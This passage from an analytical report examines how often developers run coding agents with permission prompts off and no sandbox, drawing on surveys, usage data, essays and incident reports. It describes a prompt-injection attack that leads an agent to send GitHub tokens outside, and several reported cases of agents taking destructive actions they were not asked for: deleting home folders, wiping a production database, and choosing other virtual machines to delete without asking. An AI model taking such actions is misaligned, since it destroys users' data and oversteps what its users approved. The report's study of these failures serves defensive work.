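Because of that start date, users who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had been signed up for about five months at most, so they averaged roughly five or more sessions a day. Such heavy users are probably not typical of professional developers. The group also excludes people who disliked the tool or used it only occasionally. The rise from 20% to more than 40% may therefore partly reflect who kept using the tool, as well as individual users changing their habits.

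Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust." Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so Anthropic adds that some of the increase may come from users who always wanted more independence and learned how to configure it. Approval fatigue would also produce a gradual rise, and the logs record only that a session ran without approvals, not why.

The February and August figures measure different things but are compatible. A session that begins in `bypassPermissions` will normally count as fully auto-approved, but one that begins in another mode might become so later. The August figure of 25% also covers all users rather than a group defined by experience. Together, the figures suggest that roughly a fifth to two-fifths of Claude Code's interactive sessions ran without prompts before auto mode became the default, with heavy users at the top of the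 range.

Auto mode became the default on the individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, so a developer could then have a session without prompts without choosing to. Before that date, such a session almost always reflected a decision by the user. A new measurement would probably show far more unprompted sessions, most of them with an automated reviewer, and it would no longer indicate how many developers had chosen to remove the prompts.

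### What OpenAI's staff use

According to figures published by OpenAI (Trębacz and colleagues), most of the tokens its employees used in Codex's desktop app in April 2026 came from Auto-review mode, and the share was growing. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and the share of tokens can be far from the share of sessions. If one session in ten used Auto-review and each of those used ten times as many tokens as the others, Auto-review would account for 53% of the total. Such a gap is likely because the mode is designed for long unattended sessions.

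Unlike Claude Code's `bypassPermissions`, Auto-review keeps the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. About 93% of them (9,280) stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual approval mode, all 720 would have required the user's approval.

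The 713 approved actions, however, did run outside the sandbox, so a count of "sandboxed sessions" would include sessions that were not fully isolated. Saved rules add to the problem. In Codex, a rule that allows commands with a given beginning lets them run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's users allowed every command starting with `python`. One employee had allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with no sandbox.

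Trębacz and colleagues give no share for full access. The staff configuration that OpenAI (2026) published in May rules it out, but lets certain routine commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including some that read pull requests from GitHub or query a cluster of servers. The habits of OpenAI's employees show that developers can work mostly without prompts while keeping a sandbox. But these employees are unusual in having a security team that sets these limits, so they are a poor guide to what a freelancer does on a laptop.

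### Public session logs

Independent researchers can study how people use agents only if someone shares the sessions. The largest such collection is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public GitHub repositories. Developers opt in by installing a tool from Entire.io that records their sessions and links them to the resulting code. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the collection includes more than 2 million tool calls, over 45% of which are shell commands.

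Baumann and colleagues labeled these records of what agents do in practice by how successful each session was, how the user behaved, what each prompt was for and whether the user pushed back. The labels don't cover permission mode, so they can't be used to count sessions by mode. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, which shows some supervision but doesn't establish which mode was in use, since a developer can also interrupt an agent in skip-permission mode.

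Isolation would be harder to detect in logs like these, because a command such as `npm test` looks the same in a container and on a laptop, although file paths can offer clues. The sample would also need careful interpretation. Baumann and colleagues describe its contributors as early adopters, and people who publish complete session logs may well be more relaxed about agents than most.

### Surveys of approval and isolation

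Surveys can ask about both facts at once, though people's memories and good intentions affect the answers. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media and the paid survey service Prolific, and offered six dollars per response. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and rejected the rest, mostly because people had finished too quickly. Claude Code was the agent respondents used most often, at 79%.

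The survey's 203 respondents reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Among respondents who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

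Respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve requests without close review (70%, against 43% of other respondents). The difference persisted after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents, so knowing the risk apparently does not make people read the prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may watch the agent's output instead of its requests, which 57% reported doing. Approving without close review can also be sensible when an action is familiar or harmless.

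These answers describe how people handle the prompts they see, not how many people have switched prompts off. Respondents may have turned some prompts off, and Wu and colleagues did not ask about allow rules. They found that 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions and that 53% restricted the agent's access. Restricting access is the closest the published results come to isolation, but it could mean anything from a rule protecting one file to a virtual machine, so the 53% can't be taken as the share of developers who use sandboxes.

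*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox that Prasakis built for Macs and reports a survey that included the question, "Have you used an isolation environment for AI coding agents?" Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently used an isolation environment, seven (10.3%) had stopped using one and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. Among the current users, 12 used Docker's sandboxes, nine used a full virtual machine and seven used nono, which applies operating-system rules without a virtual machine. Two kept a separate computer for their agents.

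Prasakis rightly treats the result as an informal signal. The 68 respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community in Zurich and forums at Georgia Tech, and 23 of them worked in cybersecurity. A security-minded group probably isolates its agents more than most developers do, and Prasakis expects real adoption to be well below 38.2%. Even a random sample of 68 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 50%.

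The definition also introduces an error in the other direction, by undercounting isolation. Of the 35 people who had never used an isolation environment, seven said one reason was that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If all seven had that sandbox on, the share with some form of isolation would rise from 38.2% to 48.5%. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, and 26 respondents used Codex, so others may have been running commands in a sandbox without thinking of it as an isolation environment. But someone who believes Claude Code's sandbox is protecting them may never have enabled it.

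The survey counts people rather than sessions, so a respondent who uses a virtual machine for risky work and the bare host for everything else would answer yes. Prasakis also did not ask about permission modes, so the survey cannot show whether the people who isolate their agents are the ones who turn prompts off.

### Estimating sessions with neither prompts nor isolation

The missing number is the share of sessions that run with prompts off and without isolation. If *s* is the share of all sessions with prompts off, and *c* is the share of those sessions that run isolated, this share is *s*(1 − *c*). For example, if 40 of 100 sessions have prompts off and a quarter of those 40 run in containers, 30 of the 100 run with neither prompts nor isolation.

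The values of *s* below come from Anthropic's figures for new and experienced users. The values of *c* are assumptions, chosen only to show how much the answer depends on *c*.

| Share with prompts off (*s*) | None isolated (*c* = 0%, assumed) | A quarter isolated (*c* = 25%, assumed) | Half isolated (*c* = 50%, assumed) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

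The exposed share ranges from 10% to 40%. Halving *s* has the same effect as raising *c* from zero to a half, so better data on prompts alone cannot determine the share. The two unknowns probably also vary together, since beginners and heavy users may differ both in how often they use containers and in how often they turn off prompts.

Prasakis's 38.2% describes all the respondents who use agents, so it can't stand in for *c*, which applies only to sessions with prompts off. Suppose that 38 of every 100 sessions ran isolated and 40 had prompts off. The number of sessions with neither prompts nor isolation could be as low as two, if developers isolated the agent only when they turned prompts off, or as high as 40, if the isolated sessions all belonged to cautious developers who also kept prompts on.

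Anthropic's documentation tells users to isolate the agent before using `bypassPermissions`, and someone who has built a container has less reason to read each prompt. Both are reasons to expect *c* to be above the overall rate of isolation. However, Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with more safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 development activities with the use of various safeguards, and none of the 110 pairings was statistically significant. This is only slight evidence against a high *c*, because their measure of autonomy is broader than turning prompts off and a sample of 203 can miss weak relationships.

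Auto mode complicates the calculation because its sessions also have prompts off. Assuming the new default raised *s* to 80% and *c* stayed at 25%, the exposed share would be 60%, far above anything in the table. But many of those sessions would have a reviewer checking the agent's actions, and some would belong to users who had previously worked in `bypassPermissions` with no reviewer. The formula would show exposure rising even if the least protected sessions had become rarer. A useful count would therefore record whether a person approved each session's actions, whether a reviewer did, and whether anything confined the commands.

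## The reasons developers give

Developers who turn off permission prompts usually say that the prompts interrupt them and that they want to leave the agent working alone. They could turn off prompts for the same reasons inside a container. The reasons they give for staying on the bare host are that Git can undo the agent's mistakes, that nothing bad has happened yet, and that isolation takes too long to set up.

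### Prompts interrupt the work

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee, who sometimes turns off approval prompts altogether, said they defeat the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another found it exhausting to read and approve each request, and a third said there was no way to get through them all.

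In the survey, 107 people answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Deadlines can make this worse. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, is unnerved by developers who give agents unrestricted access, but admits to usually approving commands when asked.

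These complaints explain why people stop reading prompts, but not why they run agents without isolation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees paid less attention to requests because they relied on a sandbox. Some people who approve every request unread may therefore be in less danger, because they use a sandbox, than someone who reads carefully on the bare host.

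### Unattended and parallel sessions

Willison (2025) argues that approval prompts are not only tedious but also make coding agents less effective. *Designing agentic loops* describes these agents as brute-force tools that try something, check the result and try again until they reach a clear goal. To speed up a slow database query, for example, an agent can add an index, time the query, drop the index and test another. If it has to wait for approval at each step, it makes far fewer attempts.

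Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts, said that the program without permission prompts "feels like a completely different product". The default mode at the time needed his constant attention, but without the prompts he could do something else while it worked. He gave three examples from the previous 48 hours. In one, Claude Code got a text-recognition model running on an NVIDIA Spark, a small computer whose ARM processor makes such work harder. This took 40 minutes and three further instructions, while he had breakfast and worked on other projects. In the other two, it ran Python inside a WebAssembly sandbox and turned a 2001 Perl tool for counting lines of code into a web page. None was a priority, and he finished useful work alongside them.

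In the same talk, Willison told the audience never to use the mode he had just praised, because of the risk of prompt injection. He said developers should assume that anyone who can get text into the model's input controls what the agent does next. He showed an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which text on a web page requesting "help debugging" could trick an agent into sending GitHub tokens to an outside server. Willison considers a sandbox the only credible defence, preferably on someone else's computer. He says file access is easy to limit and network access is much harder, but network limits stop stolen data from leaving.

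His examples largely follow his own advice. The text-recognition job ran in a fresh Docker container on a separate machine. The Python experiment and the Perl project both started in Anthropic's cloud service, though the Perl project later moved to his laptop. The talk is good evidence that removing permission prompts changes what a developer can do with an agent, but it gives almost no support for removing them on the bare host.

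Other developers also want to let agents work unattended. The Substack post *Running Claude Code Without Guardrails* describes giving Claude a task inside a container and walking away while it installs packages, hits errors and fixes them. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Running Claude Code dangerously (safely)* built a sandbox from Linux tools and was glad that it removed the stress of constantly monitoring agents. Permission prompts are especially awkward with several agents because one person has to answer them all. If four agents each ask a question every two minutes, the developer gets one every 30 seconds on average.

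Most of these accounts are from before auto mode became Claude Code's default. Developers can now leave Claude Code running unattended with an automated reviewer, and Codex's `never` policy allows unattended work inside its sandbox. Wanting to leave an agent unattended is therefore a weaker reason to choose skip-permission mode than it was in 2025.

### Git as a way to undo mistakes

Some developers worry less about an agent's mistakes because they expect to be able to undo them. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and Git, the version-control system, to recover from bad deletions. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) also describes developers who recorded an agent's progress in version control so they could roll it back.

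Developers who rely on Git for protection can restore committed files, but not uncommitted work, databases or the rest of the home folder, and Git cannot take back a stolen key. An unrestricted agent can also delete the project's `.git` folder, which holds the history, so recovery may depend on a copy elsewhere.

An exchange in a Hacker News thread that Willison started as simonw in late September 2025 shows how easily people overlook this. A developer reported that a Cursor agent had changed the live Kubernetes cluster running the company's software, despite an explicit rule against it. Another commenter recommended making the agent work on Git branches, so that the worst outcome would be a discarded branch and some wasted tokens. But the agent had changed the cluster directly, so a branch would not have stopped it.

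Many developers seem to know that Git is not enough protection. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% would never allow it. Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy. In 34 of the 175 usable answers (19%), developers wanted the damage from mistakes to be limited or undone. They would have had less reason to ask for this if version control already did it.

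### Nothing bad has happened yet

In the thread started by simonw, one user said they had used Claude Code for 1,000 hours or more without it doing anything unwanted, and asked why they should run it in a sandbox. A record that long is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. If losses came at random, on average once every 333 hours, about one user in 20 would still get through 1,000 hours without one. For someone using it 20 hours a week, that rate would mean a loss roughly every four months.

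The record is even less useful for predicting attacks, because their frequency depends on what attackers choose to do. Willison replied that the user had been safe because nobody had yet tried a prompt injection on them. He conceded that such attacks were still "vanishingly rare" outside researchers' demonstrations, which made the user's confidence understandable at the time. Another commenter argued that the risk disappears if the agent reads nothing from outside. Willison agreed, but said this is hard to ensure. He had seen Claude Code download a public copy of a JavaScript library to debug a problem, and a PDF in the project folder can also contain hidden instructions.

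An agent's good record also makes developers less watchful. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that permissions had been a concern at first, but after a run of similar requests, "I stopped caring". In their survey, 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely once it has worked reliably. The same experience can therefore lead a developer both to stop reading prompts and to see no need for a sandbox, so neither control is in place if the agent later makes a mistake.

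### Isolation takes time to set up

Warski, a developer who wanted Claude Code to take an issue to a pull request, ruled out running it on the host without permission prompts because it might leak a private SSH key. Setting up a dev container instead was "not so trivial" and took a couple of hours. In the thread started by simonw, a Linux user called containers and virtual machines "friction" compared with working directly on the files.

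That user's simpler solution was a separate account on the same computer, with access to the project through a shared group. The Substack post *Dangerously Skip Permissions* describes a similar setup, where the agent's account has no administrator rights and has its own browser, SSH keys and GitHub token, mostly with read-only access. The agent still shares the machine but no longer has the developer's identity, so it is not running on the bare host as defined earlier.

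For a developer who has already turned off the prompts, a container usually makes the agent no faster, so the set-up time has to be justified by the losses it prevents. As a hypothetical example, two hours of set-up would break even in a year if it removed a 5% chance of losing 40 hours of work. Someone with a single ten-minute task could reasonably skip it. But one set-up can protect many later sessions, and each session on the bare host carries the risk again. Counting only the developer's hours also omits the harm a leaked credential could do to an employer or its customers.

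Willison lists three ways to work without approval prompts: use a secure sandbox, use someone else's computer, or take the risk. He says "Most people choose option 3" but gives no count. His claim is plausible, but the usage figures are not enough to confirm or refute it.

Developers do not seem to object to boundaries themselves. In about a third of the answers that Wu and colleagues collected on greater autonomy (60 of 175), developers asked for agents that work within set permissions and other limits. One respondent wanted to choose exactly what an agent could access, change or delete without supervising every action, which is close to a description of isolation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources.

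### The Granola essay

In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Fisher, a founding engineer at the software company Granola, defends skip-permission mode on safety grounds. Fisher describes an ordinary session in which Claude asks to write a script, and the developer approves because writing a file seems harmless. Claude asks to run it, and the developer reviews it and approves. The script has a bug, so Claude edits it and asks to rerun it, and the developer reads the change and approves. After several rounds without trouble, the developer stops reading. Approving the script now means approving whatever it does, so the developer has the risk of skip-permission mode and still has to sit at the keyboard.

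Fisher then compares the agent with a new employee. Nobody reads every script the employee runs. Instead, the employee gets accounts with limited rights, and each service checks those rights when a script makes a request. Fisher wants developers to give an agent credentials in the same way and let it run any script with them.

The essay ends by comparing two colleagues. Bob keeps the approval prompts on, and Alice turns them off. Fisher worries more about Bob, because his caution suggests his machine holds credentials he doesn't trust Claude with, and one day he will approve something he shouldn't. Fisher concludes that Alice's choice is safer because it forces her to set up proper permissions.

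Developers who cite prompt fatigue are mostly right. In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, people refused less often as the prompts accumulated, so prompts stop little once a user is tired. But prompts also let developers steer the agent. Wu and colleagues found that developers stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or changed more than they asked (51%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). One Hacker News commenter approved every step in Gemini CLI partly to catch a wrong turn early, "rather than 20 steps down that road". Developers who use prompts this way would lose that chance to correct the agent if they switched them off, even in a perfect sandbox.

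The comparison with an employee doesn't hold on the developer's own laptop. A cloud service can refuse a request made with a read-only token, but no service checks a shell command that accesses `~/Documents` or `~/.ssh`. An agent given a limited token can still use the developer's full credentials if they are in the home folder. Giving an agent its own identity therefore also requires separating it from the developer's account, with a second user account, a container or a virtual machine. Fisher mentions none of these. The Substack post *Dangerously Skip Permissions* describes its writer's setup, which had both a separate account and limited tokens.

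Skip-permission mode does not force developers to limit the agent's credentials. After one warning, Claude Code starts the same way on a laptop full of production keys as in an empty container. A developer who skips permission prompts is safer than one who keeps them only if she has restricted the agent, and the other developer could do the same with prompts on.

Fisher's argument supports isolation whether the prompts are on or off. With isolation, turning the prompts off is a reasonable trade, because the developer can leave while the agent works and gives up only a small chance of catching a command that harms something inside the boundary. On the bare host, the argument shows only that prompts are a weak control, which is a poor reason to remove them when nothing else protects the files.

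### The LessWrong exchange

Many members of the forum LessWrong are concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. In a January 2026 post there, *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, one member criticised some people focused on AI safety for letting coding agents run "completely unrestricted", and responded to three defences of the practice.

The member wrote that today's agents may not be dangerous yet, but that models improve every few months while habits tend to stay the same. The member advised anyone who accepts a small chance of losing all their files to say so explicitly, so that they notice when the possible loss becomes worse. Other developers argue that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the member replied that risks, unlike benefits, are hard to see. The member suggested setting hard limits on the damage an agent can do, then getting as much work out of it as possible within them. Isolation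 sets such limits and keeps the advantage of working without prompts that Willison described.

The third defence is specific to this readership. Some people expect danger to arrive in one large jump, when someone builds an AI that can improve itself. They conclude that a laptop's permission settings don't matter, because no agent can cause a catastrophe before the jump and no setting can prevent one after it. The member admitted that this simplifies the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group most associated with it, but replied that ordinary harms such as stolen data come much earlier. The member added that people still remove asbestos from their roofs in a country threatened by a nuclear power. The reply is sound because the defence covers only catastrophe, and the developer's own files are at risk either way.

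The member thought that someone using Claude to run and test code would "probably be fine" as of January 2026, and recommended no protection. Several readers recommended some. One suggested Docker, and another already ran Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` inside a container that held only what the agent needed. A third recommended using a system whose loss would not matter. This reader thought a virtual machine on an important computer gave too little protection, because agents were becoming nearly as good as human experts at finding security holes.

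Another reader said prompts had failed because Claude Code asked for about 100 permissions an hour and each took too long to judge, so they approved requests without looking closely. They wanted a second agent to handle the requests, which is roughly what auto mode now does. Their complaint is only about prompts. The reader with the container uses the flag the post is named after but is not on the bare host, so criticising the flag misses the difference between that reader and someone who uses it on a laptop full of credentials.

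### What experienced developers report about supervision

Not all developers leave their agents unattended. Huang and colleagues watched 13 professionals work with agents for about 45 minutes each, between August and October 2025, and analysed survey responses from another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers invited people to take the survey through public email addresses on GitHub, and about 6% responded.

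All 13 professionals controlled the software's design, its implementation or both. Nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code but closely checked what the program did. Two of those three also refused extra packages the agent tried to install. On average, the professionals had the agent carry out 2.1 steps per instruction. Two had written plans of 70 or more steps but never let the agent do more than six at a time. In the survey, respondents reported changing the agent's code about half the time, and one said they never let the agent be completely autonomous.

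This seems to contradict Willison, but his three projects were experiments he could abandon without much loss, while many of the observed sessions involved production software or ongoing work. Survey respondents also favoured agents for prototypes, and 31 of the 99 used more than one agent. A developer can supervise an agent closely on a customer's system and leave one alone on a weekend project.

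The study does not show how any of these developers confined their agents. None of the survey's 13 main questions covered permission prompts, containers or any other boundary, and the reported observations concern plans, prompts and code. "Control" in the study means control over the software being written. A participant could have reviewed every changed line while running the agent in skip-permission mode on the bare host, and that review would miss a command that reads an SSH key, because the command changes no code. The finding that professionals keep control of their agents is therefore not evidence that they isolate them, or even that they read the agents' commands.

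### Stated reasons and actual ones

Blog posts probably make isolation look more common than it is, because developers who spend an afternoon building a sandbox have more to write about than those who just type the flag on a laptop. The studies have a similar sampling problem. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and acknowledge that they may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

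Developers' accounts of their own habits are also sometimes inconsistent. In that survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Many also said they adjust their oversight to the importance or risk of the task. Wu and colleagues found that the type of activity, such as testing or planning, explained only 2.1% of the variation in how much autonomy developers gave agents, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Activity type is a rough measure of risk, but the gap suggests that personal habit matters more than developers' explanations imply.

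Developers may also arrive at some of these reasons after the decision. Someone who turned off the prompts on their first day had no clean record to rely on yet, though a clean record since then can explain why they never turned them back on. Even people who know the risk sometimes take it. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" and recommends sandboxes, admitted under the username simonw to sometimes running agents in skip-permission mode while "basically crossing my fingers", and called it a bad idea.

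Set-up time is the easiest of these reasons to test because a vendor can remove it by shipping the sandbox already switched on, as Codex does. If set-up time is the real obstacle, developers should leave the sandbox on. If many turn it off, the likelier reason is that it interferes with their work, for example by making builds or tests fail.

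## Reported losses on unprotected machines

Within a week of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, three developers reported that it had deleted files or data it had no instructions to touch. OpenAI investigated and found that such deletions happened most often when Codex ran without the automated reviewer and in full-access mode, which removes the sandbox and the permission prompts. Two of the developers lost files from their home folders, most of which a sandbox would have protected. The third lost a live database, and limits on file access might not have prevented that.

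### The GPT-5.6 deletions

Matt Shumer, a tech investor, posted first. On 10 July he gave a clean-up task to GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the three models covered in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that he was using Ultra mode, in which Sol delegates work to other models. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) records that one of these models, assigned to review the work, got the location of the home folder wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which deletes everything in Shumer's home folder without moving it to the Trash. He stopped the command part-way, but it had already deleted what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac.

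Joey Kudish, a developer, described a similar error. Sol finished his task correctly, then began a clean-up he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish restored them from backups. Ticong (2026) reports both cases in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* and adds that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode.

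Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, reported three days after Shumer that Sol had deleted his company's production database. He had earlier defended the model in an internal discussion and blamed the first loss on the user's settings, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos was also in full-access mode and quotes him as saying, "This has never happened to me before with any other model, ever." His experience shows that a clean record with earlier models is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

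On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions. According to his statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the deletions "most commonly" occurred with full access on and both the sandbox and the automated reviewer off. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, goes further and claims that no reported deletion happened behind the sandbox or the approval prompts. Sottiaux's wording allows for exceptions, and Ticong doesn't give Kudish's settings, so OpenAI's version is safer to rely on.

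OpenAI had seen related behaviour before the release. According to Ticong's report on the system card, the model could be too persistent and could treat an action as permitted unless it was explicitly prohibited. In one internal test case, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and force-deleted their workspaces. This is an overeager action in Anthropic's sense, and confining the agent's shell would not have prevented it if the agent's job required permission to delete virtual machines.

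### How the home folder became a temporary folder

Sottiaux's explanation involves `HOME`, the environment variable that holds the path of the user's home folder, where many programs keep their settings and caches. To test a program without disturbing the developer's real settings, an agent can start it with `HOME` set to an empty temporary folder, then delete that folder after the test. GPT-5.6 tried to redefine `HOME` in this way but deleted the real home folder by mistake.

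The sketch below shows one way this can happen. The `echo` command only prints its text, so nothing is deleted.

```sh
sh -c 'HOME=/tmp/scratch; echo "working in $HOME"'
sh -c 'echo rm -rf "$HOME"'
```

On the Mac of a user called Ana, it prints:

```text
working in /tmp/scratch
rm -rf /Users/ana
```

The first line changes `HOME` only inside the shell it starts. The second line starts another shell, which inherits the original value, so the clean-up command targets Ana's real home folder. An agent that runs each command in a fresh shell can easily make this mistake if it sets the variable in one command and cleans up in a later one. Sottiaux did not explain how the override failed, so this sketch may not match what happened on Shumer's machine.

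A permission prompt would have been a weak safeguard here. A developer who saw `rm -rf "$HOME"` after a series of test commands would have had to remember that the agent meant to change `HOME` and work out whether the change was still in effect. The command in Shumer's case contained the full path, which is easier to recognise, but only if the developer is still reading the prompts.

Codex's default sandbox would have stopped most of the damage. Developers usually keep their projects inside the home folder, and `rm -rf` continues past files it cannot delete, so the command could still have emptied the project while failing everywhere else. The sandbox also protects the project's `.git` folder, so the developer could have restored the committed files but would have lost the uncommitted ones.

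### The production database

Lemos's loss had a different cause. In the screenshot he posted, the model explained that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the database tables. Integration tests check that a program works with the services it depends on, and they often wipe the database before each run so that every test starts from the same data. That is harmless on a test copy, but these tests ran against the database that held customers' data.

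To cause this loss, the test program only had to connect to the database with a login that allowed it to clear tables, without deleting any files on Lemos's computer. A sandbox that limited file access but left the network open would not have prevented this, and neither would a container with the same login inside it. Codex's default sandbox also blocks the network, so it would probably have stopped a connection to a remote database. But a developer whose tests need a database has a good reason to allow that connection, which removes the protection.

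The more reliable safeguard would have been to keep the production login out of the agent's reach or to give the agent a read-only login. Reports can easily merge the two kinds of loss. For example, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, combines them into a single incident, while the AI Incident Database lists the database loss separately.

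### OpenAI's response

Sottiaux said OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way even when a user had turned off the safeguards. According to the InfoWorld report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), he promised an update to the "developer message", more guidance towards safer permission modes, and additional safeguards in the harness. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes the first of these as an update to OpenAI's developer documentation, but a developer message normally means instructions that the harness sends to the model.

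The August changes fit that second reading. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarises a follow-up in which Sottiaux said that OpenAI had instructed Codex not to reuse system environment variables such as `HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletions and added training against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder, says that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also closed a way for users to enter full-access mode unintentionally.

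Several Slashdot commenters blamed the victims for deliberately choosing unsafe settings. Shumer acknowledged using the mode, but the last of OpenAI's changes implies that some users could have been in it without choosing it. Renascence does not explain how that could happen or how many people it affected.

The checks and the instruction both address the known mechanism. The checks are stronger because a model can ignore an instruction, but they still work by filtering commands, and neither summary mentions whether they cover a script that deletes files by other means. Sottiaux had also promised a detailed post-mortem "in the coming days", but none has surfaced. The closest substitute is the August follow-up, which is known only through these brief summaries.

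Complaints about destructive actions continued after the fix. By November 2026, a user called lasertiger had filed a bug report against Codex with a newer model, GPT-6 Sol. In the report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger puts the cost at more than $10,000. A check on home-folder deletions covers only part of what an agent can break, and does not protect systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux machines.

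### Similar losses with Claude and earlier Codex models

Agents had deleted home folders before GPT-5.6. In December 2025, Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` on a user's Mac, according to a diagnosis by Claude that Willison (2025) quotes. The first three items are project folders, and the final `~/` is the whole home folder. In March 2026, a user of the Codex app asked GPT-5.4 to remove unnecessary files from a project on Windows, and it began deleting the main drive instead. The user puts the loss at 700 GB in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum.

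A variable error also caused a loss in August 2026, this time with Claude. The developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to clean up the temporary files his agents left behind. A test of the script's safety checks correctly identified the home folder as a dangerous target, but the test's clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Guillemot recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources.

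In September, Claude Code deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes while clearing an old test environment, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere, and the clean-up followed them into the developer's working files. The clean-up also destroyed the repository's stored history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents.

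### A study of 290 public reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which give a better picture of the range of failures than a few famous cases. The paper also proposes a file system with reversible changes. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, before GPT-5.6, and exclude duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290, 205 were GitHub issues, 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. They cover 13 agent harnesses, led by Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37).

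The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated attacks) and 83 weaknesses, where someone had found a flaw but shown no harm. They read 100 reports to develop labels for the causes, then had an agent apply the labels to all 290. They compared the agent's labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes, so the counts below add up to more than 290.

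| Source of the failure | Cause | Reports |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Model (168 reports) | Took a wrong action | 130 |
| | Did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| | Followed injected instructions | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | Guardrail failed | 147 |
| | Fixed policy did not suit the task | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | Approved actions automatically | 80 |
| | Saw a prompt that did not reveal the effect | 31 |

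Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. The share of losses that happened with prompts off may differ, because the 290 include flaws with no demonstrated harm, and people reporting bugs may not mention the permission mode. The study also didn't count the sessions with automatic approval that went well, so the 28% doesn't measure how dangerous that mode is.

Zhong and colleagues do not give a number for runs without isolation. Their closest label is "sandbox misfit", a kind of guardrail failure found in 41 reports. It covers sandboxes that blocked legitimate work, such as test suites and builds, and sandboxes that allowed harm inside their limits. Some of those 41 users had a sandbox running when the damage occurred, so the figure cannot be used as a count of runs without one.

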